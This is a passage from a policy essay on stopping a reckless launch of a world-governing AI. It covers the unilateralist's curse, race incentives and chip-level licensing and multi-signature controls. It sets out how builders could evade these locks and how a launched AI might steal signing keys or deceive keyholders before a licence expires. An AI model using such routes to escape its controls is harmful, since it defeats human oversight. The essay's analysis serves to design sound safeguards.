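Shared evidence weakens the curse, since five builders who always agree are no more likely to launch by mistake than one. But it weakens the protection from requiring agreement much more. With half the error shared, the risk under the three-of-five rule is more than twenty times as high as with independent errors. If all the reviewers rely on the same tests, perhaps supplied by the builder, adding more reviewers hardly helps. The last column of the table shows the case Cederborg worries about, a goal in which nobody can find a flaw. In a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft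 of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged that real parties would have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and that allowing for this would need a far more complex model.

Selfish motives raise the risk in another way. The model assumes that each party would be equally happy for someone else to take a good action. That can't be assumed of a builder that chose its AI's goals, because its own launch is worth more to it than a rival's. According to the 2013 draft, self-interest can lead a party to take a bad action either because it overestimates its own gain or because it correctly sees that it will gain while others lose. Better evidence can correct an overestimate, but it won't stop a builder that correctly expects to gain at others' expense. If selfishness raised each builder's chance of launching from 5 to 10 per cent, the risk with five builders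 would be 41 per cent, slightly more than with ten altruistic builders at 5 per cent each.

Builders are also not a random sample of opinion, because people who thought a world-governing AI was a terrible idea mostly didn't build one. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for votes restricted to those able to act, which exclude some of the strongest opponents because they never acquired the means to act. The problem applies at least as strongly to builders' private judgements, so they probably do err towards optimism.

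Anyone who holds a copy of the weights could also launch, whether they stole it or are keeping it safe for someone else. A sixth builder with the same 5 per cent chance of launching as the others would raise the total risk from 22.6 to 26.5 per cent. But a thief probably wants to use the model. If the thief had an even chance of launching, the total risk would be 61 per cent, and a veto over the original builder wouldn't affect the thief. Such a theft would be hard to prevent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of Anthropic's safety policy by an employee who worked on it, Karnofsky (2026) argued that defending weights against the best-resourced states would take extreme measures, which he thought were incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed.

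### Three remedies and an unwilling builder

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people acting for the common good who know that others could take the same action should become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The parties can deliberate together. If the five parties in the first model pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a wrong action would fall from 58 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this is often impractical. The parties may not know who the others are, the evidence may be too dangerous to share, and people who have seen the same facts often still disagree.

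A builder unwilling to accept a veto can take part in the discussion and then launch anyway. It can also withhold the test results that look worst. The discussion might even lead it to launch sooner, if it learned there how close its rivals were to launching.

Each party can instead **correct its own judgement**, as a sensible bidder does by offering less than an item seems to be worth. A builder's decision makes a difference only if nobody else launches, so the builder should ask how good the launch is likely to be given that everyone else has considered it and declined. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, the best rule is to act only if the estimate is above 0.54 with two parties, or above 1 with four. For the harmful action with $V^* = -1$, the stricter rule cuts the risk that any of the four parties acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

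Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do this reliably. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the game theory of the problem, is more hopeful. It notes that if everyone knows the others are being cautious, their inaction is no longer a sign that they think the action is bad, so it becomes reasonable to trust one's own judgement again. But once everyone does that, inaction is again a sign that the others disapprove, and caution becomes reasonable again. The essay's solution is for a party that favours the action to take it only with a certain probability, which is about 15 per cent when there are fifteen parties who each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time. By the essay's formulas, the chance that someone takes a bad action is then about 43 per cent, compared with almost 99 per cent if they all trusted their first impressions. A majority vote would bring it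 below 2 per cent, so even perfectly rational builders would do much better to vote.

The builder makes this correction privately, so nobody else can check it. A builder determined to launch can say that it has allowed for the curse and remains confident. Once reviewers have refused, it has less excuse, because it no longer has to imagine what others think. An honest builder would then lower its estimate a good deal, unless it had reason to think the reviewers incompetent or biased.

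Under the last remedy, the parties **defer to the group** when they act, whatever they privately believe. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing who decides would work if everyone followed it, and they give the example of leaving the decision to the tallest person. More practically, the parties could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the model with five parties and $V^* = -1$, a majority vote wrongly approves the action 3 per cent of the time.

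Deference has worked at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. But the pause lasted less than a year, and the scientists wanted to cooperate and expected to return to their work.

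Bostrom and colleagues also consider a party that is unwilling to defer to the group. In their example, five nations could each carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to be bound by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might deny it a vote, partly for fairness and partly as an incentive to cooperate. That seems fair, but the fifth nation can still cool the planet. National laws have a similar gap, because if each country decides for itself, the one that most favors the project will probably allow it.

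The three remedies are advice for people who would regret a mistaken launch, so none of them restrains a builder that doesn't want to be restrained. Only deference could be made compulsory, for instance with chips that run a model only after several named parties have signed their approval.

### Whether unilateral action is usually bad

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepted the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but thought that society usually copes with the curse. He pointed out that most large cities could probably afford to start cooling the planet by spraying sulphates, but that one seems very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Governments have learned to negotiate until the powerful ones at least grudgingly agree. In other areas, society benefits when people back ideas that most others think worthless. A researcher who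 finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because the later stages of testing are there to catch them.

Armstrong named three areas where this reassurance fails: very unlikely but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. He wrote that future AI falls into all three. His response therefore supports strict rules for a launch, even though it argues against worrying about the curse in general. If nobody can undo a launch, no later stage of testing can correct a mistake, and institutions can learn from the mistake only if they survive it.

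*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the same paper, defends people who act alone, such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. It argues that society already discourages dissent through tribal loyalty, lawsuits, prison and lost promotions, so a general principle of conformity would be another obstacle to progress. The essay grants that some areas, such as weapons technology, need caution, but holds that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the danger there. It argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should explain the specific harm it would do.

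That last piece of advice is a good one for reviewers, because a refusal with reasons is harder to dismiss. But the heroes are a poor guide to launches. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if he had been wrong. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. His example is a much better argument for letting one sceptic stop something than for letting one enthusiast start it.

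The essay draws on a concession in the original paper, where Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is not at all clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 draft, they gave the example of Galileo, who might have had to obey the Church under the principle, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

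They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage, or that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may have been lucky. The many separate gambles on new ideas were in effect one large bet on science, which succeeded but could still have been unwise.

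The historical record is decent evidence against a general rule that people should conform, but weak evidence about launching a world-governing AI, since hardly any of those mavericks could have done something irreversible to the whole world. One reader commented on the essay that the curse might be good until technology entered a different phase, when it would suddenly stop being good. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. That reply is a fair warning against applying the argument to every new invention, but an AI designed to take over the government of the world is an unusually clear case.

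The concession matters more for whistleblowers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. An employee who revealed a secret launch would be in his position, and outsiders would have few better ways to learn of the launch. A norm of conformity inside the laboratory could therefore make a veto harder to enforce. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include people outside the group. A simpler answer is to forbid people to launch the AI on their own judgement but still let them decide for themselves whether to speak out.

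### When a careful builder fears a careless rival

A builder may ignore a veto because, like Cederborg's frightened team, it fears a less careful rival, which is a better reason than greed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about the company pausing its own work. It warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

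Anthropic now only recommends to the whole industry some measures that it once presented as its own commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Firstpost reported. Under the July 2026 version of the RSP, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes the same commitment if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

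Anthropic's policy could allow it to continue when rivals are close and nobody can confirm that they are safe, which is when a veto would matter most. The policy is not a plan to defy a veto, though, and Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety of all the relevant developers.

Karnofsky gives the fullest defence. He thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of them as an opportunity. In his view, if Anthropic paused alone and raised the alarm, it would look deluded and help the others raise money and recruit. He also thinks that a company is more credible proposing a draw while it leads the race than after it has dropped back. He doesn't rule out pausing alone in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a promise. Critics answered in the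 comments that a company which can rewrite its commitment at any time was never committed, and that Anthropic could do more to create the political will it says is missing. Whoever is right about Anthropic, a builder that promises to obey a veto may drop the promise before it is tested.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns the fear of a careless rival into a formula. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any mental work people can. Let $V$ be the prize for the winner, $I$ the cost of deploying, and $D$ the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. A player believes that its own AI would be safe with probability $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and its rival's with probability $\pi_{\text{rival}}$. If the winner takes the whole prize, the advantage of going first over letting the rival go first is

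$$\pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

If the player thinks both AIs are equally safe, the last term is zero and the size of the catastrophe drops out of the calculation, because both players would suffer it whoever launched. It therefore gives neither a reason to wait. If the player thinks its own AI is safer, the last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, gives it a reason to hurry.

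For example, suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, and the player gives its own AI a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's 70 per cent. Launching is worth $90-100-10=-20$ to the player, so it would rather nobody launched. But a launch by the rival is worth $-300$, so the player launches rather than let the rival do so. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the player's own launch is worth $-120$ and the rival's $-600$. The player then has a stronger reason to launch, because the gap between the two outcomes has grown from 280 to 480. The builders most afraid of disaster may therefore be the quickest to launch.

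Two rivals can each believe that their own AI is safer, though at most one of them can be right. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving fast by claiming to be more careful or to have better values than their competitors.

The formula compares the player's launch with a certain launch by the rival. If the player obeys a veto, however, the rival may fail, hesitate, or meet a veto of its own. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival launches if the builder holds back. A builder that cares only about avoiding catastrophe lowers the risk by launching only if

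$$1-\pi_{\text{self}} < q\,(1-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

With the same numbers, $0.1 < 0.3q$, so the rival's chance of launching, $q$, must exceed one in three. A builder that also counts the prize prefers to launch if $-20 > -300q$, which is true once that chance exceeds one in fifteen. Such a builder may talk sincerely about safety while the prize strongly influences its reasoning.

Much of the disagreement about racing is about $q$. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, argues that a large enough shared loss makes the race irrational for everyone, and that there may be no lasting prize because rivals may copy, steal or rediscover whatever the winner has. This argument is right if holding back makes the others hold back too. Tan assumes that the others are already racing and will not stop. He points out that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which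 cooperation can be stable when the danger is large enough, describes the situation before a race begins.

People can get $q$ badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormously powerful bomb. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on such a weapon and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was conscientious and his fear was reasonable, but he had very little information about his rival. A worried AI builder would probably be in much the same position.

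A builder can also misjudge its own AI. If outside reviewers have just refused the launch, 90 per cent is probably too high an estimate of its chance of being safe. Suppose the reviewers' reasons persuade an honest builder that the chance is 65 per cent. Its launch would then be more dangerous than the rival's, and the inequality would fail even if the rival were certain to go ahead.

Better information about rivals would help for a while. Tan expects that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind will feel able to wait, but that a player who learns that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. He also suggests sharing the prize. In his model with equally safe players, a catastrophe of 1,000, a cost of 10 and a 90 per cent chance of safety, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize to remove the incentive to launch too early. Sharing might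 deter a greedy builder, but it would do little to deter one who expects its rival to destroy the world. With the earlier figures and an equal split, the advantage of going first falls only from 280 to 200, and the remaining 200 is the saviour premium.

The argument for defying a veto therefore holds only if the rival is close to launching, is not subject to any veto, and can't be stopped in time, and if its AI is clearly more dangerous than the builder's, even after giving weight to the reviewers' refusal. This could happen, and a veto that bound only the careful builder would then do harm. But the builder can show the same evidence to the reviewers, who can compare the two AIs without standing to gain from a launch, and who could approve an imperfect launch if the alternative were worse. The builder has a good reason to overrule them only if they can't hear the case in time or can't judge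 it competently. Reviewers who want their refusals to be obeyed would have to plan for an emergency hearing and know enough about the other builders to tell whether a claimed rival is real.

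## Chips that run only with outside approval

Engineers could build AI chips that stop working, or slow drastically, unless someone other than the owner keeps renewing a signed digital permit. Reviewers who controlled the permits could stop even a builder that owned its data centres and employed only loyal staff. But most designs for such chips come from work on export controls or on treaties that limit training. A launch is much smaller and faster than the activities those designs address, so some of the designs would not stop one.

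### How an operating licence works

The permission is an operating licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes circuits that would check one using public-key cryptography. The authoriser, for example a regulator, holds a private key, which is a secret number that can sign messages. A matching public key can check the signatures but can't produce them. The manufacturer builds the public key into the chip's wiring, where the owner can't change it. After that, the same four steps repeat for as long as the chip is in use:

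1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will never use again, and the owner sends it to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with the private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

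The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each nonce has 128 random bits, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be about $10^{-25}$.

The authoriser never has to send a stop command, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip. Blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes expiry as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

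The allowance also starts from zero whenever the chip powers up, so a power cut would be much more useful to outsiders. A licensed chip would need a new signature before going back to work, whereas an ordinary chip can restart as soon as the electricity returns. The outsiders would still have to wait for the backup generators to run out.

### Where to put the lock

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across each chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right, and that part stops working when the allowance runs out. Attackers would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas they usually need to find only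 one weakness in a computer system.

Petrie, Aarne and two other researchers propose using a second processor instead, in a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, inside a sealed enclosure, and has access to all data and instructions passing in and out. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A guarantee processor can apply far more detailed rules than a security block can, and its makers can change the rules through signed updates. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody had yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

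A scheme from RAND, an American research institute, would slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. According to Ansari, the chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, which switches on processor features for customers who have paid for them.

A slowdown is gentler on an honest customer whose renewal arrives late. Against a launch, though, 1 per cent is far too much. The invented builder's 100,000 chips would still do the work of 1,000 chips at full speed, which is enough for about 62 copies of its AI. To leave the builder with less than one copy's worth of work, the fallback speed $f$ would have to satisfy

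$$100{,}000 \times f < 16, \quad \text{or} \quad f < 0.016\%.$$

This slightly understates the RAND scheme's effect, because the work of those 62 copies would come from 6,250 copies, each running at a hundredth of its usual speed. A chain of reasoning that normally took an hour would take more than four days. That might cripple an AI that had to react quickly to people trying to stop it, but it would hinder an AI much less if it could divide its work among thousands of copies. Reviewers could hardly know beforehand which kind they faced, so a complete stop is safer.

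### When the licence outlasts the launch

Suppose the builder's chips do stop completely when their licence expires, and each licence lasts 30 days. The builder could start a 72-hour launch just after a renewal and finish well before the next expiry. Even a launch that began at a random time would have only a 10 per cent chance of running into an expiry date.

The builder might not have to wait. If its chips renewed in groups of sixteen, spread evenly over the month, a group would receive a new licence about every seven minutes.

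An expiry date also achieves nothing if the authoriser renews the licence. The builder has customers to serve and research to do, so the authoriser would go on signing unless it found out about the launch. A licence for the general use of a chip is therefore a way of interrupting a launch and doesn't prevent one. It saves the reviewers from having to send anyone to the data centre, but they still have to notice and decide. In the worst case they decide just after a renewal, and a licence of length $T$ has to run out in full:

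$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + T < 72\ \text{hours}.$$

| Length of licence | Time left to notice and decide |
|---|---|
| 30 days | None |
| 3 days | None |
| 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 hours | 60 hours |
| 1 hour | 71 hours |

Petrie's calculation about nonces assumes two licences a day, which would give the reviewers 60 hours. But he also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut down every chip. Longer licences are reasonable for a regulator worried about stolen chips, but they would use up most or all of the time available to stop a launch. Reviewers who wanted short licences would need several independent ways to deliver them. Petrie mentions satellite links and couriers carrying storage devices.

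A builder could also stretch a licence that counts operations instead of hours. A chip running at a third of its full speed can make a 24-hour allowance last 72 hours. The builder could also leave sixteen chips switched on but idle for weeks, then use their untouched allowances for the launch. To prevent this, the licence would have to expire after a set time as well as a set amount of work, and the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't slow down.

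### Approving a particular model

If the chips needed approval to run the AI itself, reviewers wouldn't have to notice the launch to stop it. FlexHEG devices could require a signature for a specific action, and Petrie and colleagues give certain kinds of training run as an example. They also suggest that authorities could sign particular finished models as safe to run with certain safeguards.

A launch veto could build on this. The guarantee processor might compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and run the model only if the reviewers had signed that fingerprint. The chips would need a list of permitted models rather than forbidden ones, because a builder could get around a list of forbidden models by changing a single weight, which would produce a new fingerprint.

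Chips that run only with outside approval would block a launch by default, since silence would count as a refusal, as it did for Yudkowsky's Last Judge. The scheme would suit ordinary customers, who run a few popular models and seldom change them, but a builder constantly alters its model's weights during training and has to test the results. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips might run only approved models, while developers apply for a broader licence that allows general-purpose computing. The builder of a world-governing AI is the kind of developer that would hold the broader licence, and it could use that licence to launch.

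The guarantee processor also has no information about what a calculation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI searching for security flaws, which may run the same computation whether someone means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Likewise, a long test of a world-governing AI might involve almost the same computation as its launch. The main difference would be whether its outputs reached the real world.

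Reviewers could limit tests to a group of chips with a restricted connection to the outside. FlexHEG devices could verify how the owner had connected the chips and how much data could leave. But even a slow connection can carry text, which might be all the AI needed to hire people or break into other computers. The reviewers would have to cut the connection or inspect everything that passed through it. They would need tests to reach a verdict, and unless they ran those tests on machines they controlled, they could easily approve conditions that made a launch possible.

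Small groups of chips are a further problem because they might be exempt from licensing. Petrie and colleagues discuss baseline rules that would let some computing continue without a licence, partly to limit the power of whoever issues the licences. One option is to exempt any cluster too small to do anything highly dangerous. They argue that determined people can always obtain a little unrestricted compute, so restricting very small computations is mostly futile.

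That exemption makes sense for a treaty about frontier training, but a launch might need only sixteen chips. If regulators set the limit when sixteen chips couldn't run anything very dangerous, better models could later make it too high. Regulators might then be unable to lower it, because forcing owners to update a baseline is inherently hard. A launch veto would need a much smaller exemption, or none.

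FlexHEG devices could make up for many of these gaps by encrypting a model's weights so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. The builder then couldn't run the model on ordinary chips, even in a cluster on its own premises. This would work only if the builder trained the model on FlexHEG devices and the rule was in force before training finished. It wouldn't help against a builder that already had an unencrypted copy of the weights.

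### Requiring several signatures

A single authoriser might make a mistake, give in to pressure or abuse its power. Multi-party approval gives several parties their own private keys, and the chip accepts a licence only if enough of them have signed it. Petrie recommends this mainly to protect against stolen keys. Petrie and colleagues apply it to international politics, and suggest requiring signatures from all or a majority of a chosen set of governments.

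They also mention a looser arrangement in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. This would reproduce the unilateralist's curse, because the most permissive government would decide for everyone.

Requiring three signatures out of five would avoid this, but no single party would then have a veto. If a review board held one of the five keys and refused to sign, any three of the others could still approve the launch. To give the board a veto, the chips would always have to require its signature, perhaps along with signatures from any two of the other four parties.

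Requiring a particular party's signature is a problem if licences expire every twelve hours, because every chip stops when a renewal fails. Suppose each of the five parties is unreachable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If all five had to sign, about 36 renewals a year would fail. If any three could sign, a renewal would fail about once in 140 years. If the board and any two others had to sign, about seven a year would fail, almost all of them because the board was unreachable. To prevent most of those failures, the board would need several offices able to sign on its behalf, but each office would be another place from which a signing key could be stolen.

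Approval of a particular model doesn't have this drawback, because only the launch is delayed if a signer is asleep or offline. Reviewers could therefore use a lenient rule for keeping chips running and a strict one, even unanimity, for a launch.

The signers' power also depends on who makes the chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that even a powerful state would find it hard to abandon a rule signed by several states on its own, but that a state with chip factories could start producing unlocked chips again. Their simple model suggests that an agreement would be stable provided that a state that broke it had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race for dominance, the participants put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more, and they valued winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

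These figures are roughly the break-even point if losing is worth nothing, since

$$0.75 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01,$$

where the existing balance is worth 1. A builder that expects its AI to rescue humanity would value success at far more than 1.5. Such an agreement would therefore depend on other states discovering the new chips early enough to keep the builder's chance of winning low.

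### How much of this exists

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari compared multi-party control of training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Ansari rated the idea speculative, the lowest of four readiness levels, and found no prototype. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who should hold them, or what should happen if a signer failed to respond. The surveyed proposals concern starting a training run, so even a working version would need changes before it could control whether a finished model runs.

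Off-switches built into chips did slightly better, as a technology that needs research and development. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If the companies had begun in April 2026, the controls would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. AI systems could now speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and owners would have to retire the old ones. Builders could easily have a world-governing AI before the controls are widespread.

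Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, may offer a quicker route. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they could already verify their firmware, prevent owners from reinstalling older versions, and store data securely when switched off. These security features are fairly common, and public documents suggested that the H100 had all three. According to the paper, attackers might defeat the scheme, but they might need expensive equipment and would struggle to do it reliably on thousands of chips. The difficulty of scale would matter less to a builder planning a launch, who would have to defeat the scheme on only sixteen chips.

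Some of the components are already in commercial use. The H100 has secret keys that Nvidia fuses into it during manufacture, and it can prove to another computer what firmware it is running. Cloud companies use such features to protect customers' data. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, these protections didn't yet cover work spread across several GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia makes for AI), and one copy of the invented builder's AI needs sixteen. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover such work.

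### Why location checks are not a launch veto

By December 2026, the American debate about chip controls was mostly about smuggling. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The main legislative response is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to have a way to check whether advanced chips have gone to forbidden places.

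Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that companies export, re-export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be either a signal that reveals the chip's approximate location or a periodic inspection. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should instead arrive at random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects them can move the evidence.

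The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). By mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's bill, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

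In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the checks. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

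Nvidia's actions support Foster. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require cloud providers known as neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, probably under 1 per cent of the AI chips in use, going by Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

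EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software relies partly on how long signals take to arrive. In the general method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Voltgrid News, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

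Locating a chip to within 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Accuracy hardly matters for a launch veto, because a builder can launch from chips that are exactly where they should be, and a chip's location doesn't show which model it is running. The committee's text also covers only chips abroad, so it wouldn't apply to an American company's data centre in Memphis.

Location checks could still help indirectly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that they would let owners prove their chips hadn't gone to forbidden customers, and a reliable register of chips would make it harder for a builder to assemble a secret cluster. The checks would also give manufacturers and regulators practice at identifying chips remotely, which a licensing scheme would require. But Nvidia most strongly opposes the further step of disabling chips.

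Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that its existence undermined users' trust. Nvidia says any such built-in control would be a gift to hackers, and lists medical scanners and air-traffic systems among the machines that use its chips.

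Part of this argument is about secret controls, and a published licensing scheme would not be secret. A rule could also exempt the chips in scanners. The worry about a single point of failure is serious, though, and Petrie shares it. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places. Nvidia also objects that a kill switch would be beyond the user's control. A launch veto has to be beyond the builder's control to be binding, so no design could satisfy that objection and still enforce the veto.

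Manufacturers have one commercial reason to change their minds. The firmware proposal suggests that licences might let them sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. A domestic builder can already buy any chips it wants, so it would gain nothing from a lock.

### Possession, older chips and stolen keys

A builder may own its chips for years, and its engineers could work on them in private. Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the main adversary he considers is a secret project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion. At 10,000 security blocks per chip, such a project would have to bypass 100 million blocks. Sixteen chips have only 160,000. That is still many blocks, but a method of bypassing them that is too slow and unreliable for a large data centre might be good enough for a builder that needed only one working copy.

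Ansari argues that nobody should expect chips to resist every attack by a state. The survey proposes a lower standard, that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. This makes sense for a treaty about training, because inspectors who find a broken seal after a month may still have time to respond. In a launch, the seal would have to alert someone within hours. It would be better if tampering disabled the chip, which FlexHEG's enclosure could do.

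Older chips are a more immediate problem, because a new lock does nothing to the millions already sold. If 99.9 per cent of the hypothetical builder's chips had perfect locks, the remaining hundred could still run six copies of its AI. Locks on chips alone would stop a launch only if the builder could get fewer than sixteen unlocked chips, including any it rented, borrowed or stole. No registry is likely to be complete enough to ensure that. Encrypted weights are therefore far more promising than licences alone, since they would make the old chips useless for running that model.

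A builder with stolen signing keys could issue its own licences. Petrie recommends requiring several signatures, keeping the keys in specialised secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys would limit the damage from ordinary smuggling but would help little here, because if each key covered 10,000 chips, a single stolen key would unlock enough chips for 625 copies of the AI. The authoriser could not simply cancel a stolen key, because the matching public key would be built into the chips' wiring and the chips would continue to accept its signatures.

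A builder could also start the AI on a valid licence and have it look for ways to steal the keys or deceive the people who hold them before the licence ran out. Reviewers should keep the signing computers off the internet and have people approve each unusual request in person, even though this would slow frequent renewals.

### Cryptography that nobody can replace

When someone finds a weakness in a website's cryptography, engineers can usually install a new method, but they can't change one built into a chip's circuits. Ansari notes that abandoning a cryptographic method fixed in hardware may require replacing the hardware itself. Petrie assumes in his calculations that chips last five years, so a lock would have to stay secure for at least that long.

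Petrie worries about future quantum computers and about states that secretly know of cryptographic weaknesses. But the lock has to stop the builder of the most capable AI, and that builder might be the first to find a new weakness, perhaps by having the AI look for one. A builder planning a forbidden launch would have a strong reason to keep the discovery secret.

As a defence, Petrie suggests building several kinds of security block into a chip, with different cryptographic methods, some of them resistant to quantum computers, so that one discovery wouldn't defeat them all. But a method that resists every attack known when the chip is designed may not resist attacks that a much more capable AI could find.

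Some blocks could work without cryptography. In Petrie's version, each block shares a secret list of 10,000 random bits with the authoriser. To renew the licence, the authoriser must supply the bits at 50 positions that the block picks at random. No mathematical discovery would help an attacker work out unrevealed bits. But each licence reveals up to 50 new bits, so after about 100 licences an attacker could know half the list. Guessing the remaining bits of a licence would then take about a year, because the block allows only one attempt per second.

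Petrie proposes that these blocks renew monthly so that the list lasts five years. Renewing them twice a day would require a list about 36 times as long in every block. With monthly renewal, if an AI broke all the cryptographic blocks, only the monthly licence would remain, and the builder could launch the day after a renewal.

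## Placing the weights and the computers in other hands

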